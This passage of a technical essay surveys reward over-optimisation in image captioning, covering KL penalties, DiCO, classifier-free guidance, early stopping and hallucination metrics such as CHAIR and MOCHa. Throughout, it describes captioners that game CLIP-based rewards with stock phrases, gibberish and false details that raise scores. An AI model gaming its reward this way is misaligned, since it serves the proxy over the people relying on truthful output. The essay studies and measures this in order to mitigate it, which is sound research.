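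We can write down the best solution exactly, and *EXACT* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each $p(c)$ to zero:

$$r(c)-\beta\left(\log\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $p(c)$ gives $p_0(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every caption. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to one, so the best captioner is

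$$p^*(c)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}\qquad\text{with}\qquad Z=\sum_c p_0(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}$$

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets this as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward supplies the log-likelihood.

For two captions $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and the odds become

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

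Suppose caption $a$ scores 0.05 higher than caption $b$ in CLIPScore. With $\beta=0.2$, the odds shift in favour of $a$ by a factor of 1.3, and with $\beta=0.01$, by a factor of about 150. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same number changes nothing, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. A CLIPScore gap of 0.05 is a cosine gap of 0.02, which equals one point in ESPER's reward, so a $\beta$ of 0.2 there would shift the odds by a factor of about 150.

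### Why some gaming gets through

The KL penalty depends only on how probable a caption was at the start. Suppose the starting captioner adds "in the background" to 5% of its captions, and that this raises CLIPScore by 0.05. The optimal captioner under the penalty adds the phrase to 6% of captions at $\beta=0.2$ and to 89% at $\beta=0.01$. If "stance ear stance" raises the score by the same amount but has a starting probability of one in a billion, its probability stays below one in six million even at $\beta=0.01$. So the penalty should block gibberish well but do little to stop stock phrases.

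It also holds back good captions. If a correct but unusual detail had a starting probability of 0.1% and raised CLIPScore by 0.05, its probability would rise only to 0.13% at $\beta=0.2$. A $\beta$ high enough to stop all gaming would also stop the captioner from becoming much more specific.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a scorer makes very large errors often enough, a model trained with a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are rare enough, loosening the penalty does raise true quality. CLIPScore has a maximum, so a captioner trained on it can't reach an arbitrarily high reward.

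A fixed limit on distance from the starting model is also crude. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that, with KL penalties, true quality kept rising only while the trained model stayed close to the starting model. The paper's explanation is that a reward model scores texts reliably farther from the starting model in some directions than in others, so a fixed limit is too strict in some directions and too loose in others.

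### From a penalty to a preference loss

One could add the KL penalty to self-critical training. DiCO instead adapts a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for language models. They solved the formula for the best model for the reward:

$$r(c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(c)}{p_0(c)}+\beta\log Z$$

They then assumed that people prefer text $a$ to text $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $Z$, which nobody could compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. The difference depends only on the texts' probabilities under the two models, so ordinary gradient descent can fit the trained model directly to a collection of preferences.

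Captioning has no large collection of human preferences. Moratelli and colleagues tried to manage with what there was, about 50,000 rated captions of 3,500 images. They trained a reward model on the ratings and optimised a captioner against it with PPO, but CIDEr fell from 126.6 to 57.9 and R@1 from 27.7 to 24.7. In DiCO, a CLIP-based scorer supplies the preferences instead. One training step goes like this:

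1. The captioner writes five captions of an image by beam search.
2. A frozen scorer, either CLIPScore or PAC-Score, scores all five. The caption with the highest score is the winner, $c_+$, and the other four are the losers, $c_1$ to $c_4$.
3. Each loser gets a weight $a_i$ that grows with its distance from the winner. With $E$ for the scorer and a temperature $\tau$ of 1/300,

$$a_i=\frac{\exp\big((E(c_+)-E(c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((E(c_+)-E(c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

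4. The captioner's weights $\theta$ change to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c_+)}{p_0(c_+)}-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{4}a_i\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p_0(c_i)}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the captioner in training and $p_0$ is the frozen copy from before this stage.

The low temperature makes the weights very uneven. If the losers trail the winner by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the worst gets 95% of the weight and the next worst nearly 5%. The uneven weighting has only a modest effect on results. With equal weights and CLIPScore as the scorer, CIDEr was 79.5 instead of 82.6, and R@1 was 45.7 instead of 46.5.

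At the start, the captioner and its copy are identical, so the expression in the large brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each step makes the winner more probable and the losers less probable, relative to the copy. This push weakens as the expression grows. At $\beta=0.2$, the expression reaches 2 when the winner's odds against the losers are 22,000 times their value under the copy, and the push is then about a quarter of its original strength.

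DiCO sets a softer limit than the KL objective does. The KL objective has a best value for the odds, beyond which the penalty grows by more than the reward. In DiCO, the highest-scoring caption always counts as the winner, however narrow its lead, so if the same caption kept winning, the loss would keep falling as the odds in its favour grew. Moratelli and colleagues derived the loss from the KL objective, but how far the captioner drifts presumably also depends on how long it trains.

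### DiCO's results

Moratelli and colleagues compared DiCO with self-critical training on the same small transformer. The table gives their results on COCO's test images with ViT-L/14 as the image encoder.

| Training | Scorer | CIDEr | CLIPScore | R@1 | Repeated words per caption | Classified as grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | – | 126.6 | 0.758 | 27.7 | 1.4 | – |
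| Self-critical | CLIPScore | 1.1 | 0.865 | 43.3 | 8.8 | 2.6% |
| DiCO | CLIPScore | 82.6 | 0.837 | 46.5 | 1.7 | 95.4% |
| Self-critical | PAC-Score | 51.1 | 0.805 | 46.7 | 4.6 | 72.6% |
| DiCO | PAC-Score | 89.1 | 0.812 | 50.9 | 2.1 | 94.3% |

With CLIPScore as the scorer, DiCO raised CLIPScore less than self-critical training did but ended with a higher R@1. Self-critical training's extra gain in CLIPScore evidently did not improve retrieval.

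The comparison is even clearer with the RN50 encoder and PAC-Score, because both methods reached an R@1 of 44.3. CIDEr was 79.8 for DiCO and 32.2 for self-critical training, and DiCO's captions repeated 2.1 words, compared with 5.5 for self-critical training. DiCO also did better on nocaps, which has images unlike COCO's. With ViT-L/14 and PAC-Score, its CIDEr there was 74.3, against 44.8 for self-critical training.

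DiCO with the original CLIPScore did about as well as self-critical training with Self-Cap's retrained scorer. Across the three image encoders, CIDEr ranged from 78.9 to 82.6 for DiCO and from 72.0 to 82.7 for Self-Cap, with similar R@1. Restraining the captioner therefore helped about as much as retraining the scorer, and it did not require collecting bad captions first.

Stock phrases persisted more than gibberish under DiCO, as one would expect from a KL penalty. DiCO's captions for the five photographs that Moratelli and colleagues tracked during self-critical training contain no "surface poles", but two still end with "in the background".

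DiCO also works with other scorers. With CIDEr as the scorer, it scored about 144 on CIDEr, slightly above the 143.3 from self-critical training. It can also avoid the broken-off endings common in CIDEr-trained captions. For one image, the self-critical caption stops at "under an umbrella on a", while DiCO's ends with "on the beach".

Moratelli and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.3. Higher values kept CIDEr above 100 but gave lower CLIPScores and PAC-Scores, and lower values did the opposite. They chose 0.2 as a compromise. They didn't measure grammar or repetition at the other values, so it is unclear how high $\beta$ must be to keep captions readable.

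The number of losers had a similar effect. With one loser per image and PAC-Score as the scorer, CIDEr was 109.5 and R@1 was 41.4. With four, CIDEr was 89.1 and R@1 was 50.9, and using seven changed little. One loser seems like a good compromise, since it achieves more than half of the gain in recall with less than half of the loss in CIDEr.

### Near-parity with BLIP-2

The human study that compared DiCO with other CLIP-trained captioners also included four captioners of other kinds. DiCO was trained with PAC-Score as its scorer, and more than 50 people judged captions of 1,000 images. The table shows how often they preferred each of these four captioners' captions to DiCO's, with ties again counted as half.

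| Rival captioner | More helpful | More correct |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| SmallCap | 27.8% | 36.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 49.1% | 48.6% |

BLIP-2 is a far larger captioner trained on many images and texts, so a tie is impressive for a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers. The study collected about 3,000 judgements. If they were split evenly among the seven rivals, each comparison would have about 430 judgements and a margin of error of about five points, so the data can't show which of DiCO and BLIP-2 is better. DiCO's lead in helpfulness over self-critical training with PAC-Score, where the rival won 44.6%, is only just outside that margin.

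DiCO's R@1 was 50.9 and BLIP-2's was 31.4, yet people found their captions equally helpful, so higher recall doesn't necessarily mean more helpful captions. Some of DiCO's extra recall may come from wording that suits CLIP, and some from details that readers don't care about.

### Is it the penalty or the choice of captions?

DiCO has two features that could keep its captions fluent. It compares the captioner with a frozen copy, and it trains only on captions to which the captioner already assigns high probability. The $\beta$ experiment can't separate their effects, because at $\beta=0$ the loss is 0.69 whatever the captioner does, so the captioner learns nothing.

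Learning from likely captions isn't enough by itself to keep the captioner close to ordinary language. Cho and colleagues also trained on captions from beam search, and their captioner still collapsed with CLIPScore as the reward. The captions that are likely under the model change as it trains, so without a fixed point of comparison, each step can start from slightly worse language than the last.

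An experiment in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* comes closest to a direct test, although it used clip-art scenes and a trained listener instead of CLIP. A speaker described one of two similar images, and people had to pick the one it had described, so guessing would succeed half the time. The last column shows how probable the descriptions were under a text-only language model.

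| Speaker | People correct | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward training | 78% | −8.6 |
| Trained on the reward, no KL penalty | 62% | −442 |
| Trained on the reward, with KL penalty | 69% | −11.8 |
| Frozen captioner, best of 20 samples | 78–86% | −9.0 to −10.2 |

Without the KL penalty, one description degenerated into repetitions of "camping". The penalty prevented this, but people still did worse than with the untrained captioner. In the last row, reward training changed only a small model that chose among 20 of the captioner's captions, and the best version of this model helped people considerably. When the listener was frozen instead of learning along with the speaker, people were right 75% of the time with the KL penalty and up to 87% when the small model chose the caption.

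This favours choosing among a frozen captioner's samples over training with a KL penalty, but the comparison is uneven because the model that chose could see both images, while the captioner trained on the reward saw only the one it had to describe. Choosing also requires generating 20 captions per image, and it fails if none of them is good.

DiCO lies between these approaches. It chooses among likely captions, but the captioner that produces them keeps changing. Its comparison with the frozen copy is probably important, given what happened to Cho and colleagues' captioner. But DiCO also differs from self-critical training because each of its steps reinforces one of the captioner's own sentences, while self-critical training often only makes a caption less likely. Running self-critical training with a KL penalty, and DiCO with the frozen copy removed from the loss, would help show how much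 the frozen copy matters, but Moratelli and colleagues report neither run.

### Stopping early

Training a captioner for less time also keeps it near its starting point, and takes less compute. Gao and colleagues found that this worked as well as a KL penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they left the penalty out of their other experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that the two methods still produce different models, because the penalised model has a higher proxy reward at the same distance from the starting point.

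Early stopping needs a signal other than the reward. Moratelli and colleagues' rule uses RefCLIPScore, so it requires human captions only for the validation images. But early stopping can only select the best checkpoint of a run, and in self-critical training with CLIPScore, even the best checkpoint was worse than the starting model. With DiCO, RefCLIPScore rose from 0.811 to 0.824, so early stopping could preserve a gain.

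*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. The rule prevented over-optimisation in every simulated environment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Training still has to be stopped in time when a preference loss replaces reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found over-optimisation with three such losses and with language models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

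### Specific captions without a CLIP reward

DiCO's CIDEr score is still about 40 points below that of teacher forcing. An experiment by Kornblith and colleagues helps show how much of this gap comes from making captions more specific. They steered a captioner without any reward from CLIP, using classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation.

Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned a captioner on COCO and hid the image in half of the examples, so that it learned to predict words both with and without a picture. When it writes a caption, it runs both ways at every step and picks the word $w$ with the highest value of

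$$\log p(w)+\gamma\,\big(\log p(w\mid I)-\log p(w)\big)$$

where both probabilities also depend on the words so far. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.02 without it, and "dachshund" has 0.10 and 0.0005. Ordinary decoding, with $\gamma=1$, picks "dog". At $\gamma=2$ the captioner compares $0.30^2/0.02=4.5$ with $0.10^2/0.0005=20$ and picks "dachshund".

| Guidance scale γ | R@1 | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Words per caption |
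|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26.5 | 126.1 | 0.775 | 9.6 |
| 1.2 | 31.3 | 124.1 | 0.785 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 36.6 | 113.2 | 0.796 | 9.4 |
| 2.0 | 44.6 | 78.6 | 0.808 | 9.3 |
| 3.0 | 49.4 | 41.7 | 0.808 | 10.7 |
| 4.0 | 44.7 | 17.3 | 0.782 | 19.9 |

Up to a scale of 2, the captions become more specific without getting longer. On photographs of dogs, the share of captions that name a breed rose from 1.9% to 42.4%, and the named breed was correct about as often as before. Recall also improved with a different retriever from CLIP, with R@1 rising from 40.1 to 64.9 when CoCa was used.

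At a scale of 3, the grammar breaks down and the captioner invents words such as "dingroomy". At 4, even recall falls. Kornblith and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two predictions is a noisy estimate of how strongly a text identifies its image. If so, raising the scale too far amplifies the captioner's own errors, which is a form of over-optimisation.

Guidance is closely related to the KL penalty. It favours captions with a high value of

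$$p(c\mid I)\left(\frac{p(c\mid I)}{p(c)}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

which is the formula for the best captioner under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and $\beta=1/(\gamma-1)$. An ideal CLIP would measure the same ratio. With its scaling factor at the cap of 100, a CLIPScore reward with $\beta=0.025$ would then correspond to a guidance scale of 2, and $\beta=0.2$ to a scale of only 1.13. This is a rough comparison, since real CLIP is far from ideal and greedy decoding doesn't sample. But a scale of 1.2 raised R@1 by 5 points, while DiCO with CLIPScore and $\beta=0.2$ raised it by 19, which is further evidence that DiCO's $\beta$ doesn't hold the captioner as tightly as the KL formula suggests.

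Both captioners started with a CIDEr of about 126 and an R@1 of about 27. At an R@1 of around 45, guidance had a CIDEr of 78.6, and DiCO with CLIPScore as its reward had a CIDEr of 82.6. The models differ in architecture, training data and decoding, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that making captions this specific lowers CIDEr to about 80 when the references are short and general. The further fall to 1.1 under self-critical training isn't necessary for this much specificity.

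The trade-off isn't completely fixed. Kornblith and colleagues also multiplied in the probabilities of a separate language model given ten detailed captions as examples. This gave an R@1 of 39.6 and a CIDEr of 114.4, both slightly better than guidance alone at a scale of 1.6 (39.0 and 109.3).

As in DiCO's comparison with BLIP-2, people did not clearly prefer the captions with higher recall. For 4,945 images, Kornblith and colleagues asked which of two captions was better, the ordinary one or one written at a guidance scale of 2. People chose the guided caption 49.8% of the time and the ordinary one 48.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the form also asked which caption was more descriptive, people chose the guided one on that question but slightly favoured the ordinary one overall. People in both studies could see the image while they judged. Specific captions clearly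 helped in Dessì and colleagues' study, where readers had to find the image from the caption alone.

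## Are more distinctive captions also true?

Readers need a caption to be fluent, distinctive and faithful. A faithful caption describes only what the image shows. A caption can have two of these properties and lack the third. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph of people jumping on a flight of stairs. "Several people outdoors" would be fluent and true, but generic. "People jumping stairs stairs air" would be true and fairly distinctive, but not fluent. The captioner BLIP-2 wrote "A group of people jumping on a skateboard", which is fluent and probably distinctive enough to help someone find the picture, but there is no skateboard in it.

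Researchers call such a detail a hallucination. More specific captions contain more statements that could be wrong, and *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes detailed captioning as a trade-off between precision and coverage.

### How a false detail can raise the reward

CLIP learned which texts accompany which images on the web. Photographs of people in mid-air above a staircase often come with texts about skateboarding, so CLIP's vector for such a photograph probably points partly towards those texts, even if nobody in the picture has a skateboard.

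The effect appears in a toy version of CLIP whose vectors have three components, for people, stairs and skateboarding. The target image has the vector (0.60, 0.60, 0.53), and a second image, of people standing on stairs, has (0.71, 0.71, 0).

| Caption | Vector | Cosine with target | Cosine with second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on stairs | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| People on stairs with a skateboard | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 1.00 | 0.82 |

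Real cosines are much lower, but the false detail still raises the caption's similarity to the target, which increases CLIPScore. It also makes the retriever pick the target instead of the second image, which increases a contrastive reward. A true detail such as "jumping" could do the same. The reward does not depend on which detail is true, so the captioner learns whichever word it tends to write and CLIP links more strongly to the image.

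People who pick an image from a caption can't catch false details either, such as the "bird" that helped a reader in the human test by Dessì and colleagues.

A retrieval reward can also remove false details. If a captioner mentions an oven in every kitchen caption, the word makes the caption a worse match for an image of a kitchen without one, and CLIP is good at detecting wrong nouns, as its FOIL result showed. Researchers therefore need to measure whether training makes captions more or less true.

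### Counting hallucinated objects

Gaur and colleagues measured it with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with COCO's annotations. It covers 80 types of object and gives two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

They captioned 10,000 COCO images before and after training with DiscriTune's reward and random distractors.

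| Training | Hallucinated objects | Share of objects mentioned | Share of captions | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 1,255 | 8.4% | 11.7% | 107.8 |
| Retrieval reward, 20 passes | 1,033 | 7.0% | 9.8% | 108.2 |
| Retrieval reward, 100 passes | 1,102 | 7.3% | 9.6% | 92.4 |

(The published table has the labels of the two percentages the other way round. That is probably a mistake, because Gaur and colleagues write that the percentage of hallucinated objects rose with long training, and only the first of these columns does.)

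Twenty training passes removed 18% of the hallucinated objects, so in this experiment more distinctive captions were also truer. Longer training brought back about a third of the removed errors, but this increase of 69 objects could be due to chance and is far too small to explain the 16-point fall in CIDEr.

CHAIR does not measure errors in colours, numbers or relations, and Gaur and colleagues argue that this is where the reward makes captions less accurate. They found that captioners trained on this reward tend to invent attributes, and do so more when training also changes the image encoder. One such captioner gave a forklift's red colour to a train. A scorer that treats a caption much like a bag of words can miss this error, because "red", "train" and "forklift" all fit the picture. However, the evidence for these errors consists of selected examples, not counts.

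Gaur and colleagues also found that, at equal retrieval performance, CIDEr was 104 when they trained GPT-2 and 97.2 when they trained the image encoder. They conclude that changing the encoder makes captions less faithful. But CIDEr doesn't distinguish false details from true ones that the annotators left out. Gaur and colleagues themselves show correct short captions that score close to zero against long references.

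### Starting captions and harder distractors

Their remedy has two parts. The first gives the captioner better captions to imitate before reward training begins. A language model, Mistral 7B, merges the five human captions of an image into one. A multimodal model, InstructBLIP, separately describes the image. Mistral then adds details from this description to the merged caption, keeping the human version wherever the two conflict. For a picture of zebras, InstructBLIP's description included a "river or lake" and drinking. The annotators had written that the zebras were grazing and standing at a watering hole, so the combined caption left out InstructBLIP's details.

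The table shows how well CLIP could find images from each kind of caption, and how many hallucinations people counted in the captions of 60 images.

| Captions | Words | R@1, 100 random images | R@1, groups of 3 similar images | Hallucinations in 60 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single human caption | 10.5 | 80.9 | 51.1 | – |
| Merged human captions | 20.1 | 88.9 | 53.6 | 7 |
| InstructBLIP's description | 51.1 | 86.9 | 53.7 | 16 |
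| Combined caption | 41.5 | 91.3 | 57.5 | 9 |

The merged captions and InstructBLIP's descriptions were about equally easy to retrieve, but the descriptions contained more than twice as many hallucinations per image. They were also two and a half times as long, so they contained no more errors per word. The merged captions had errors for 7 of the 60 images, compared with 12 for InstructBLIP's descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. Five of the seven errors in the merged captions came from the human captions.

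The second part is the schedule, which gradually enlarges the groups of similar images during training. When training started from the combined captions, the schedule raised CIDEr by 3 points compared with random distractors, while every fixed group size Gaur and colleagues tried, from 2 to 20 images, lowered it slightly. They conclude that the schedule preserves faithfulness. But they report CHAIR only for the captioner that started from ordinary COCO captions and trained against random distractors, so we don't know whether their best captioner hallucinates less.

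Adding CIDEr to the reward made captions less distinctive when the references were COCO's short captions, lowering R@1 in groups of three from 67.2 to 59.6, but more distinctive when the references were the combined captions, raising it from 65.2 to 67.7. Matching the references conflicts with being distinctive mainly when the references are short and general.

### Rewarding truth directly

Ben-Kish and colleagues put truth into the reward itself. Their method, MOCHa, uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. If $p$ is the average probability that caption $c$ contradicts a human caption of the image, the fidelity reward is $r_f = 1-2p$. A caption with a contradiction probability of 0.1 gets 0.8, and one with 0.9 gets −0.8. The adequacy reward $r_a$ is BERTScore, which compares the caption's words with the reference's by their vectors and so penalises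 missing detail. The full reward is

$$r(c)=\alpha\,r_f(c)+(1-\alpha)\,r_a(c)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c)}{p_0(c)}$$

where the last term is a KL penalty and $\alpha$ is 0.5. They trained several captioners with PPO, and removed one term at a time for BLIP-Large.

| Reward | Hallucinated share of objects (CHAIR) | Probability of contradiction | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 2.3% | 0.244 | 138.4 |
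| Full reward | 2.1% | 0.206 | 139.6 |
| Without fidelity | 2.8% | 0.249 | 142.3 |
| Without adequacy | 1.5% | 0.174 | 132.9 |
| Without KL penalty | 1.4% | 0.135 | 98.9 |

The captioner without the fidelity reward has the highest CIDEr score but also hallucinates the most, which is a good reason not to use CIDEr to measure whether captions are true.

Without the KL penalty, the captioner hallucinated least but wrote generic captions, such as "some giraffes in the field" for a picture of a giraffe at a tree. Ben-Kish and colleagues call this over-optimisation of the fidelity reward. Unlike CLIP rewards, which push captioners towards too many details, a fidelity reward pushes them towards too few, because a less detailed caption has less in it that could be wrong. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) describes the same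 problem with a reward of 1 − CHAIR. A model can raise this reward by naming fewer objects, so the method adds other terms.

MOCHa's gains are modest, and its reward doesn't use the image. A false detail that the human captions neither mention nor contradict can go unpenalised, and a true detail they omit adds nothing to the fidelity reward. This probably keeps captions close to COCO's level of detail. The main results don't include retrieval, so they don't show whether the captions became more or less distinctive.

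### CLIP as the judge of truth

Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, used CLIP to reduce hallucinations. They first had GPT-4 insert a false object, attribute or relation into 1,000 detailed captions. They kept the 256 false versions to which LLaVA-1.5, a large multimodal model, assigned a higher probability than the original. CLIP gave the true caption the higher score in 83% of the cases with an invented object, and in at least 59% for the other types. CLIP's scores are therefore useful, but for some types of error a CLIP-based reward would still be higher for the false caption in up to 41% of cases.

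The preference data came from small multimodal models in the MobileVLM family, which captioned a large pool of images, and DFN, a large CLIP-type model, which scored the captions. For each image, the two captions with the largest gap in score became a preferred and a rejected example, provided that the gap in cosine similarity was above 0.02 and the captions had similar lengths. The length rule is important because longer captions can name more objects, which raises CLIP's score. With some question-and-answer pairs added, this gave 750,000 pairs for one pass of direct preference optimisation, the method that DiCO adapts. DiCO scores new captions at every training step, but here all the scoring was finished before training began, so training could not reward new wording that exploited CLIP.

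AMBER, a benchmark with human annotations, measures hallucination in the resulting descriptions.

| Model | Hallucinated share of objects | Share of the image's objects mentioned | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8% → 3.7% | 51.0% → 47.8% | 36.4% → 16.6% |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8% → 4.2% | 39.6% → 38.9% | 8.9% → 10.8% |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8% → 4.7% | 38.7% → 41.5% | 11.1% → 13.1% |
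| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4% → 4.0% | 38.9% → 38.0% | 10.4% → 10.1% |

LLaVA's hallucinations fell by half, and its descriptions included only slightly fewer of the objects in the image. The MobileVLM models hardly changed, and the two smaller ones hallucinated in more of their descriptions. Ouali and colleagues report that all four models improved on AMBER's overall score, but that score also includes yes-or-no questions about the image, which account for nearly all of the MobileVLM gains. LLaVA may have improved partly by learning the more cautious style of the MobileVLM captions, since those models hallucinated less to begin with.

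The choice of scorer mattered a great deal. The smallest model's overall score on AMBER rose from 81.4 to 85.3 with DFN but fell to 79.8 with the original CLIP ViT-L/14. Training a CLIP-type model specifically to detect hallucinations may help further. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) reports that such a model picks up cues that standard CLIP does not explicitly encode.

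Ouali and colleagues also tested whether the models' descriptions became both more specific and correct. Each model described the main object in a picture, and SigLIP's text encoder matched the description to a list of class names. The researchers used SigLIP to avoid testing with a model too similar to the one that had chosen the training pairs. On photographs of pets, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 44.8%.

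### Using retrieval to find errors

Jia and colleagues use retrieval to locate the mistakes in a caption. During training, their method Re3Cap works as follows:

1. A multimodal model writes five captions of an image.
2. An image encoder finds the three most similar images in a large collection of described images. A text encoder finds the three descriptions closest to each caption.
3. A program links retrieved sentences with nearly the same meaning and keeps groups in which every sentence has at least two links. This filters out details that only one description mentions.
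4. Content that only the caption retrieved is a possible hallucination, and content that only the image retrieved is a possible omission. The model receives both lists and rewrites its caption.
5. A reward scores the new caption, and training teaches the model to write it from the image alone.

If a caption describes a cat on a sofa but the image shows it on a bed, the method retrieves sofas for the caption and beds for the image. It then flags the sofa as an error and the bed as an omission.

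The next table compares Re3Cap with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same CLIP reward. The test set has 500 images with long human descriptions. Each cell gives the score for objects, then attributes, then relations.

| Model | Before training | CLIP reward | CLIP reward with Re3Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 59.4 / 48.0 / 9.2 | 61.8 / 53.6 / 18.4 | 68.5 / 57.7 / 23.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 66.5 / 52.7 / 17.6 | 67.3 / 54.6 / 26.3 | 71.9 / 58.4 / 32.7 |
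| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.1 / 52.3 / 24.4 | 68.2 / 55.3 / 24.8 | 69.4 / 55.7 / 30.3 |

Even the plain CLIP reward improved every score, but training was short and included a small KL penalty. CLIP scored about 65,000 captions, roughly a fortieth of the number in Cho and colleagues' run.

The scores for objects and attributes are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, so they can rise while captions become less true. Suppose that 90% of the objects a captioner mentions are correct and that it covers half of the objects in the reference. Its F1 is 0.64. If its coverage rises to 65% but only 80% of the objects it mentions are correct, F1 rises to 0.72, although the share of false objects has doubled. Jia and colleagues' main results don't separate precision from recall.

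Re3Cap could also introduce the errors it is meant to find. If all three lookalikes of a kitchen contain a kettle, the method suggests adding one to the caption, whether or not this kitchen has one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on the size and quality of the collection.

### Scoring single words

Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, look for errors within a caption by hiding words from CLIP's text encoder. For a set of hidden words $W$, they compute

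$$v(W)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\text{CLIPScore}(c\setminus W, I_i)-\text{CLIPScore}(c, I_i)\Big)$$

where $c\setminus W$ is the caption without those words and the $I_i$ are copies of the image with random patches hidden. A positive value means that the caption fits better without the words. Averaging over many random sets gives each word an error score, and the method flags words above a threshold. Captions with known errors determine the threshold, in a way that keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. On three test sets, this simple method was competitive with more specialised ones.

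However, this method would be a poor guard against errors encouraged by a CLIP reward. In the toy example, hiding "skateboard" lowers the cosine with the target from 1.00 to 0.85, so the method would treat it as one of the best words in the caption. It is least able to find false words that spread because they raise the CLIP score. The statistical guarantee also assumes that new captions resemble those used to set the threshold, but reward training changes the captions.

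### Checks that don't rely on the reward model

Recall has the same circularity if the CLIP model that supplied the reward also does the retrieval. Every error in that model that the captioner learned to exploit during training then also counts as success in the evaluation.

A second retriever helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the CLIP model used for the reward. Suppose R@1 rises by 10 points with the reward model and by 8 with another model. If none of the gain from exploited errors carries over to the second model, the real gain is 8 points. If half carries over, it is 6, and if four fifths carries over, it is zero. Models trained on similar web data probably share many associations, such as the one between stairs and skateboards. Even if the second retriever shared no errors with the reward model, it could find the right image from a caption that contains false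 details.

Counting false details is a more direct test of truth, and asking people is better still. These are the checks in the four main studies here:

| Study | Different retriever or matcher | Counts of details | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues | None; CLIP gave the reward and did the retrieval | CHAIR, for one type of training | Errors in training captions only |
| Ben-Kish and colleagues | Not needed; no CLIP reward | CHAIR and OpenCHAIR | Accuracy of the two metrics |
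| Ouali and colleagues | SigLIP, for classification | AMBER | Annotations in AMBER |
| Jia and colleagues | None | Objects, attributes and relations | None in the main results |

The automatic counts can also be wrong. OpenCHAIR, Ben-Kish and colleagues' extension of CHAIR, covers about 2,400 types of object instead of 80. It uses pictures generated from captions, and a language model decides whether each object a captioner mentions belongs in the picture. When people checked 428 objects from BLIP-2's captions, OpenCHAIR had found all 54 hallucinations but had also flagged 42 objects that were in the pictures. In a similar check, CHAIR found only 5 of 9 hallucinations and raised 3 false alarms. OpenCHAIR raises false alarms because the text used to generate a picture doesn't mention everything in it. Captions that describe more of the background would probably trigger more of them, so the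 metric may overstate hallucination in distinctive captions. *OVFact*, by Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, uses visual grounding tools instead of human reference captions to check long captions against the image, and measures both factual precision and descriptiveness.

The accuracy ratings in Zhang and colleagues' human study and the dog breeds in Kornblith and colleagues' guided captions suggest that captions can become more specific without becoming less true. But Zhang and colleagues kept CIDEr in the reward, and Kornblith and colleagues didn't train on CLIP's score at all.

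## What rewards do today's captioners train on, and are they gamed too?

Large vision-language models describe an image in a paragraph, whereas a COCO caption is about ten words long. The captions in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) typically run to 150–300 words and cover colours, counts, positions and any writing in the picture. The original CLIP can't process most of such a caption. Its 77-token limit includes a start and an end marker, which leaves 75 tokens for the text, or roughly 55 to 60 English words. If a program cuts off the rest, a statement at the end of a 200-word caption has no effect on the reward, whether it is true or false.

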